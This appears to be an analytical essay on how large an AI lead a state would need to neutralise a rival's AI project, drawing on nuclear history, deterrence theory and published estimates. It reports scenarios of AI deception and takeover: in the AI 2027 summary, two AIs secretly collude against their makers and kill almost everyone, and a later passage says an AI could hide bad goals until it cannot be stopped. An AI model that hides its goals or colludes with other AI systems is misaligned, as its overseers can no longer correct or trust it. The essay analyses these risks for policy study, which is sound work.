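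In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained this kind of restraint by saying that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over matters that Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but they still can't make it give way on such matters.

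This doesn't rule out every attack. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia didn't respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries were already at war, so the case is weak evidence of how a country would respond to a surprise attack in peacetime. A host would probably also tolerate losing one deniable data center more easily than an attack on its nuclear forces, unless it saw the AI project as essential to its survival.

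### Four years with a monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. For just over four years, the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and it knew that a rival would try to build one.

| Year | Bombs in the American stockpile | The Soviet program |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Stalin orders a crash program |
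| 1946 | 9 | First experimental reactor starts |
| 1947 | 13 | Work continues on a plutonium plant in the Urals |
| 1948 | 50 | First reactor for producing plutonium starts |
| 1949 | 170 | First bomb test |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have done. The early bombs came in parts, and a team of about 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. In early 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them, all B-29s in a single group in New Mexico. They couldn't fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back, so they needed bases overseas, and they were slow compared with the new jet fighters. In January 1949, the head of Strategic Air Command, Curtis LeMay, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

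American planners also didn't know how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb. In July 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. The United States found out in September, when filters on a weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust. Much of what planners knew about the Soviet interior came from German photographs captured in the war. They had little reliable information about where the main plants were, so they could plan to bomb cities but couldn't count on destroying the bomb program.

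Some people did favor using force or threatening it. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In 1948, Winston Churchill privately urged the West to threaten Soviet cities unless Soviet forces withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

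The American government instead proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Winter-Levy says American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate a preemptive nuclear attack, and they didn't want another war or the blame for starting one. They also doubted they would win quickly. In May 1949, a military committee assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or leave the Soviet army unable to advance into Western Europe.

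The United States didn't have 133 bombs until 1949, so it had the weapons for this inadequate plan only around the time its monopoly ended. By 1953, it had more than 1,000. If the first Soviet test had come in 1953, the date the CIA thought most probable, the monopoly would have lasted twice as long and ended with a far more powerful American arsenal. Four years were too short partly because the United States spent most of them building the weapons and the force to deliver them.

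A lead in AI may be quicker to use than a nuclear lead, because a developer can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns. This matters for hacking and intelligence analysis, which need little besides computers. But if the leader's AI invents a new sensor or interceptor, someone still has to manufacture it, so the nuclear case is a better guide.

### Every submarine at once

The power to retaliate usually depends on having weapons that can survive a surprise attack. Nuclear strategists call this a *secure second strike*. A *splendid first strike* is an attack that destroys the whole arsenal before the victim can respond. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, argue that AI is unlikely to give any state enough confidence to attempt one.

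The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo and destroy them all within minutes or hours. It could also try to stop the victim from ordering a response, or to shoot down whatever the victim launched. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could make the attack a disaster.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose the victim has N submarines and mobile launchers hidden at sea and on land, and the attacker destroys each with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

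p^N

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's 6 submarines and 100 launchers has only a 34 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, which they wouldn't be in reality. One good decoy might fool the attacker's system everywhere, and many more weapons would then survive.

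Submarines are especially hard to find because radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But millions of sensors would be hard to place and protect, and the other side could jam them or fool them by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

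AI looks better suited to finding mobile launchers, since states already collect more satellite images than analysts can examine. Here too, the defender has cheap responses, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. Lalwani and Winter-Levy emphasize that many of these measures don't require advanced AI.

Missile defense would have to stop any missiles that survived the strike. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, according to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. One fully loaded submarine could launch 18 times that many warheads, along with decoys.

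Attacking the command network may not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to strike back if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

The attacker can't rehearse any of this on the real target. Testing malware on a rival's nuclear network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were enough to stake the country on it. Horowitz (2026) uses the term "trust gaps" for mismatches between a technology's quality and people's belief in it. Such a gap might keep a leader from using a system that was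 good enough for a disarming strike.

How much certainty a leader needs before attacking is partly a political question. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would achieve little, since the remainder could still devastate the United States. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader convinced that a covert project was about to kill everyone might accept a risk that no president would take over an ordinary dispute. That would lower the required certainty even if the technology stayed the same.

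### The case for a disarming strike

The best argument against Winter-Levy and Lalwani is that deterrence has survived because a disarming strike is too expensive, and AI could lower that cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes this argument using the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a dollar of the other's spending. Defense is impractical if stopping a new $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but it becomes easily affordable if the interceptor costs only $100,000.

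Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, without assuming progress in robotics. Much of the cost of aerospace hardware is engineering, testing and paperwork. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand.

These numbers don't quite support the conclusion. A tenfold reduction would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the attacker's decoys would still be cheaper than either. Even that reduction looks optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and overhead made up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI eliminated those costs and changed nothing else, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from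 cheaper components and production. But a leader whose economy had grown much larger than its rival's may not need a favorable ratio, because it could afford to spend several dollars for each of the rival's.

Finding the weapons may also be easier than the earlier example of 106 hidden weapons suggests. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and much of their submarine fleets in port. A surprise attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

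If the attacker had to find only 6 submarines and had a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each, it would destroy them all 94 percent of the time, if everything else went perfectly. At 90 percent each, that falls to 53 percent. A surprise attack therefore makes the problem much smaller, but only as long as the victim suspects nothing, because a state that expected an attack could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers.

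Faster science could make submarines easier to detect. Pimpale proposes radar satellites that look for the wakes of moving submarines, lasers that can detect boats within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow a boat once it has been found. Pruet and colleagues suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of the boat's life.

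Winter-Levy is least sure of the defense against attacks on command networks. Hackers wouldn't have to disable the network permanently, because a 20-minute delay could be enough for missiles to reach the silos. AI models such as Mythos Preview have already made it easier to exploit software flaws. States can also use AI to find and fix their own flaws, and many nuclear systems use little digital technology, but outsiders can't tell how much of the network would survive.

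Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one of the restraints that mattered in the 1940s. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype in claims about AI and deterrence, especially those from people in the AI industry.

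Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case for the next few years and for modest leads, because the attacker must solve several problems at once and fails if the defender can keep any one of them unsolved. They agree that very fast AI progress could change this, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a leader can build and deploy its new weapons before its rival adapts.

### From a working model to a working weapon

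Armed forces usually take years to make use of a new technology. Pruet and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who compared a military that can't assimilate AI to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless for this reason. One former defense official told it that most programs stall between the prototype and a system that people trust in operations, because they need clean data, clear authority and connections to old systems.

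Past programs show how much the delay varies.

| System | Starting point | First use or readiness | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, AI analysis of drone video | April 2017 | December 2017 | 8 months |
| Polaris submarine missile | 1956 | November 1960 | About 4 years |
| F-35 fighter | October 2000, first prototype flight | July 2015 | Almost 15 years |
| GPS | 1978, first satellite | 1995 | 17 years |

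The milestones aren't strictly comparable, but software that analyzes existing data clearly reached users much sooner than new hardware did. A government in a hurry can build a complicated weapon in about four years, as the US did with Polaris.

The Pentagon now wants to adopt commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer argues that adopting AI quickly matters more than who makes a discovery, since rivals can copy it within months. To meet the target, the military would need people to adapt models to the smaller computers on ships and aircraft, which often lose their connection to data centers. The Army trains officers for this work but promotes them less often than their peers, which encourages them to leave.

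The leader has a period in which it can use a new weapon safely if the rival takes longer to respond than the leader takes to deploy it:

window = time for the rival to notice + time to counter − time to deploy

Suppose the leader needs 36 months to launch satellites that can track mobile launchers. The rival notices after 12 months and takes another 18 to build decoys and cover its roads. It finishes six months before the satellites are ready, so the leader never has a window in which the launchers are exposed. If AI lets the leader deploy in 18 months, and the rival notices after 6 and still needs 18 to respond, the leader has a window of six months.

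A purely digital advance could give the leader more time to act. Winter-Levy points out that if the leader suddenly got much better at analyzing data it already collected, its rivals might not know. They would be far more likely to notice a huge satellite constellation or an ocean full of sensors. Even so, the leader would need time to check the new system and prepare an attack, and it couldn't test the whole plan.

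Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a disarming capability. Every lag measured between leading American and Chinese models since 2023 has been shorter than that. A country that started seven months ahead would still be building the disarming capability when its rival reached the level of AI needed to begin. To succeed, the leader would have to widen its lead or keep the rival from using the same AI to improve its defenses. Long before the disarming capability was ready, the rival could respond out of fear by building more weapons or launching at the first sign of an attack.

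### Sabotage from behind

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states that are behind threaten to sabotage the leader's project. A lagging state can cut power lines or attack a data center without having better AI than the leader, but it must know where the important targets are and be willing to risk retaliation.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the theory into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States built superintelligence. The second is that China would then act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of 70,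 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, so the chance that all three are true is about 25 percent. That chance would be 39 percent if each probability were 10 points higher, and 15 percent if each were 10 points lower.

China might hold back from attacking because it expects to catch up anyway, or because the United States could add chips and automate research so gradually that an attack never becomes clearly necessary at any one moment. Delaney replies that ambiguity can also deter, and that China could reveal its limits by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage before considering missiles. The leader could also move its data centers underground or spread its training over many sites, but this would be slow and expensive.

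A growing lead can provoke an attack. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the leader has trained a capable enough model, destroying its training cluster won't remove the model.

MAIM also conflicts with protecting the leader's secrets. Delaney suggests that a government that wants this kind of deterrence to work might build data centers in remote places and avoid the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what it is doing and sabotage it without killing many people. Weaker security would also make it easier for a covert project to steal the leader's models.

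### Data centers in Mongolia and Canada

Plan A would make the threat of sabotage part of an agreement, and neither side would need better AI than the other to carry it out. As Davidson describes it in the Forethought essay, the United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival country. If China caught the United States cheating, it would withhold permission and destroy the American data centers, and the United States could do the same to China. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the foreign locations are meant to let each side do this without bloodshed or a world war.

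Davidson doubts that the parties would detect cheating before a rapid intelligence explosion was over, since the cheater might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Even a cheater caught halfway through could copy its models and new methods elsewhere before losing its data centers, which would give it a head start when both sides rebuilt.

Destroying the data centers quickly could be difficult too. The cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces away from the region where its data centers are. A third power would make this harder. If China could reach some of Europe's data centers and the United States could reach the rest, the United States would have to trust China to help stop a European violation.

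Davidson worries most that the victim of cheating would choose not to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works by making each side afraid to strike first. Here, if the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centers knowing that the United States would then destroy China's. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robot industries, or the United States could quickly rebuild. By then, these would make up most of both economies.

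Destroying each other's chips might leave China further behind. In Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 percent, a ratio of less than two to one. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, where they are not under threat of destruction, and the American share of those is ten times China's. If both sides destroyed everything else, China would face a ten-to-one disadvantage. Its leaders would have to believe that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was worse than that, and keep believing it through changes of government.

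One possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would do much more harm. If each side's system had a 1 percent chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be 18 percent. Governments would be risking most of their economies on an error rate they could estimate only from tests.

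Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, and that making infrastructure vulnerable doesn't necessarily make a situation stable. Canada might demand security guarantees, for example, or refuse to let anyone bomb its territory.

The agreed threat also applies to data centers at known locations. A hidden site would be outside Mongolia and Canada, and its chips could run without a rival's permission. If an open violation led both sides to destroy their declared data centers, an undiscovered covert project would gain the same advantage as under a complete shutdown.

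## Why estimates run from weeks to years

Published estimates of a useful or decisive lead range from about two weeks to five years. The three that need a full account are in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024); *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025); and Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

| Source | Date | Lead | Purpose | Speed of progress assumed | Does the author call it enough? |
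|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2019 | 0.3 to 3 years | Overpower everyone else | 10 to 100 times the Industrial Revolution | Yes, by analogy |
| Situational Awareness | 2024 | 1 to 3 years | Overpower a rival's military | A century of military progress in under 10 years | Yes |
| Situational Awareness | 2024 | A few months | Overpower a rival's military | Rapid intelligence explosion | Plausibly |
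| Situational Awareness | 2024 | 2 years | Leave time for safety | Rapid intelligence explosion | Only "healthy" |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | 2 to 6 months | Stay ahead of China | AI research 25 times as fast by August 2027 | No |
| Anthropic | 2026 | 12 to 24 months | Set rules and gain bargaining power | Transformative AI by 2028 | No, only very useful |
| Pimpale | 2026 | 2 to 5 years | Disarm a nuclear power | Hardware costs fall tenfold by the mid-2030s | Yes, if the AI is good enough |
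| AI Futures Project | 2026 | 30-fold in compute | Contain a covert project until 2040 | Slowed by agreement | Probably |
| Davidson | 2026 | About 2 weeks | Finish an explosion before others respond | 25 times the 2030 pace, in 2033 | Implied |

Only the last two estimates concern secret work, and only the AI Futures Project's is measured in compute. The others are leads in time over rivals who compete openly.

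### The Gulf War as a yardstick

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, bases his estimate of one to three years on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

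Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a 20- to 30-year advantage takes two to three years to build. A one-year lead would be enough only if progress were 20 to 30 times as fast as normal.

Like Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, this one assumes that factories speed up as much as invention does. Aschenbrenner also expects robots to automate production, but he thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. At 30 percent a year, industrial output would grow by only about 70 percent in two years, which would make it hard to replace an army's equipment in that time.

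The estimate of a few months depends instead on a capability threshold. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far more capable than people. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might disable older militaries by hacking before the leader has built much new hardware.

The Gulf War is a poor guide to neutralizing a covert project. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had months to move its forces into place. The coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons was enough to destroy Iraq's army, but not to find its secret nuclear program. The coalition bombed the enrichment plant at Tarmiya without knowing what it was.

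Aschenbrenner's two-year figure instead allows for a pause, because the leader might need to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI is safe. A leader that started two months ahead would end the pause four months behind a rival that kept going, while one that started two years ahead would still lead by 18 months. Aschenbrenner thinks an early arms-control treaty would be unstable because cheating would be too easy and too rewarding, so he argues that the United States should offer China a deal only once the United States is clearly going to win.

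Lawfare noted at the time that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on these ideas. The retrospective *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The healthy lead has not appeared either, and Raschka's 93-day gap in December 2026 is much closer to the two months Aschenbrenner feared than to two years.

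### Two months ahead in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, by about six months in mid-2026. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has cut its main data center off from outside networks. By August, OpenBrain's lead has shrunk to two months.

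In August, AI makes OpenBrain's research on methods 25 times as fast as it would be without AI, and DeepCent's 10 times as fast. At those speeds, OpenBrain's two-month lead is worth about four years of ordinary progress in methods, and DeepCent would need five months to cover the same ground. The gap then starts to widen and reaches three months in November.

In AI 2027, a fictional scenario, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". In the ending where the race continues, the American lead never does this to China. By mid-2028, the American AI is far beyond the best humans in every field, while the Chinese one was only mildly superhuman at the start of the year. Yet both countries build enormous arsenals of drones, missiles and interceptors. The two AIs, neither of which shares its makers' goals, secretly cooperate and agree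 to a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't present a lead of a few months as sufficient for anything. In their story, it mainly discourages caution. When safety researchers want to stop using a suspicious model, their opponents answer that DeepCent is just two months behind.

### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic thinks that with tighter controls on chips and distillation, China might not match a major 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. Democracies could use that time to set international rules, fix weaknesses in their own computer systems and negotiate with China about safety from a stronger position.

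Anthropic calls such a lead "enormously advantageous" but doesn't claim that it would let the United States stop a Chinese project. It describes the competition as having no finish line. It comes closest to the idea of neutralizing a rival when it hopes that better defenses would make Chinese cyberattacks less effective. There is some evidence that defenses could improve quickly. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

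Anthropic's estimate of the lead is plausible but optimistic. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If China got no more chips, it would need about 12 months to close that gap with methods that improve tenfold a year, or 26 months if they improve threefold. These figures almost match Anthropic's range. But China would keep adding some chips. If its compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently did, China would close the gap in 9 to 14 months.

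China's own production may grow more slowly than that compared with America's. An analysis that Anthropic cites expects Huawei to produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Even so, the upper half of Anthropic's range seems to require that China's chip supply nearly stop growing, that methods improve slowly, or that American companies keep much better methods to themselves.

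### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the leader needs the equivalent of 25 years of ordinary military progress, the middle of Aschenbrenner's range. The lead this takes is

25 / speed of progress

Work that takes 25 years at normal speed would take 12.5 years at twice that speed, two and a half years at 10 times, one year at 25 times, and three months at 100 times. Differences in speed alone can therefore account for most of the spread among estimates of the lead needed to overpower a rival.

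Faster AI research makes much less difference to the lead needed to *catch* a rival. If inspectors and diplomats take 23 months to find and shut down a hidden data center, they still take 23 months when AI research is going 100 times as fast, unless AI also speeds up their work. This is why people who focus on inspections can dismiss as useless a lead of a few months that looks overwhelming to people who focus on weapons.

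The time needed to field a capability sets a minimum for any estimate. Anthropic expects governments to put new AI capabilities into use in "weeks, not years", which is reasonable for software that runs on existing computers. But if the leader designs a new weapon in three months and then needs four years to build it, the time the United States needed for Polaris, the total is 51 months. Some software is slow to field too. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, notes that Stuxnet took several years to prepare. Much of the work was gathering intelligence about the target and setting up the conditions for the attack, which is harder to automate than writing code.

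Mateusz also doubts that any realistic lead would let the United States impose its values on China at an acceptable moral cost. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. The most extreme example is North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants use stone-age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact.

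The island is a better example of how little a leader may need. India governs it but can leave its inhabitants alone because they pose no danger to India. A leader that only wants to make a covert project harmless can likewise leave the host country's government and values as they are. Estimates of the lead needed for world domination are therefore too high for this purpose, unless the host would fight a nuclear war to protect the project.

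The required lead can be years longer if the country hosting the rival project has nuclear weapons. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that even a relatively undeveloped Soviet arsenal could have leveled every major American city, so the Soviet Union was safe however far it fell behind. But an American device that could shoot down all Soviet missiles would have forced the Soviet Union to act before the device was ready. *Situational Awareness* suggests that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence with mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers and with thousands of interceptors for every missile. Pimpale's estimate of two to five years is more useful because it includes time to build such drones and interceptors.

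Leakage can erase a lead of any of these sizes. Aschenbrenner thought American methods might come to give as much advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If methods improve tenfold a year, that is a lead of one to two years. But he also thought a spy could explain the essentials of those methods in a one-hour call, and he expected China to steal them unless American companies greatly improved their security.

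### Months spent on caution

A leader that pauses to make its AI safe uses up part of its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan for a responsible company that is ahead of its competitors and willing to slow down for, say, several months. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks a few months probably won't be enough to align a superintelligence, meaning to make it reliably share human values. He expects the work to take more than a year and isn't sure people could do it in ten years.

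One reason is that the worst failures may be hidden. An AI that understands its situation could conceal bad goals until nobody can stop it, so developers can't simply test a model, fix what goes wrong and try again. They may also have to halt several times and retrain with a different design. Kokotajlo thinks a few years might be enough with help from a billion trustworthy human-level AIs that think 100 times as fast as people.

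Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues nearly the opposite, that safety measures would affect the race too little to matter. That may be true of safety tests and reporting rules, but it can't be true of a long pause if the leader is only 93 days ahead, because a six-month pause would last about twice as long as the lead. A year's pause would use up all of the shortest lead in Anthropic's range and half of the longest.

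The leader could slow down instead of stopping. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces its most capable model, which speeds up research 70-fold, with a more transparent one that speeds it up 20-fold. The government then gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. If ten times the compute makes progress five times as fast, as the AI Futures Project later estimated, the extra compute would raise the speedup from 20-fold to about 38-fold, recovering a little over a third of the lost speed.

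### Three required leads

Suppose the leader has just reached a dangerous capability and a rival is some months behind. Let *s* be the time the rival needs to cover that distance, divided by the time the leader took. If *s* is 2, for example, a rival six months behind needs a year. The timing condition then gives

required lead = (time to detect + time to decide + time to act + caution) / *s*

Caution affects the estimate only if the leader needs its newest AI for the response and delays using it until it is safe. All inputs below are assumptions, and all except *s* are in months.

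| Assumed input | Fast explosion, small hidden project | Slower progress, leaking methods | Nuclear-armed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Time to decide | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Time to act | 2 | 4 | 42 |
| Caution | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total response | 20 | 23 | 57 |
| *s* | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| **Required lead** | **1.8 months** | **23 months** | **57 months** |
| Input that moves it most | Leakage, through *s* | Time to detect | Time to act |

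In the fast explosion, the hidden project has a thirtieth of the leader's compute. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how research depends on compute implies that the hidden project needs about 11 times as long as the leader to make the same progress. A lead of under two months therefore gives the leader 20 months to respond. If research speed rises only with the square root of compute, the hidden project needs about 5.5 times as long (*s* ≈ 5.5), and the required lead doubles to 3.6 months.

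Leakage matters far more, because if copied discoveries let the project keep pace with the leader, the required lead rises to 20 months, longer than any Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025. If the project steals the dangerous model itself, it is no longer behind. The small required lead also applies only to a small project. Davidson estimates that a large country cheating inside its declared data centers could go through an intelligence explosion in two weeks.

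With slower progress and leaking methods, AI gives the searchers little help, so they need the same 23 months as in the earlier example without a lead. Setting *s* to 1 means copying makes up for the project's shortage of chips. Chinese companies have roughly managed this in open competition, since their lag hasn't grown steadily even though they have much less compute. A lead at the upper end of Anthropic's range would just cover the 23 months. But if detection took nine years, as it did with Iraq's electromagnets, the required lead would be 117 months, or almost ten years. Stopping the leaks could reduce the lead needed from 23 months to about two.

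The nuclear-armed rival has a large national project that is easy to notice, so detection takes only three months. Most of the delay comes from the 42 months the leader spends building a way to disarm the rival. That figure is the middle of Pimpale's range, and the ends of the range give required leads of 39 and 75 months. If the rival would tolerate a deniable act of sabotage that took two months, the leader would need a lead of only 17 months.

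Better security could help about as much. If the rival had a sixth of the leader's compute and could copy nothing, *s* would be about 3.5 and the required lead 16 months, even if building still took the full 42 months. The calculation also assumes that the rival does not respond while the leader prepares.
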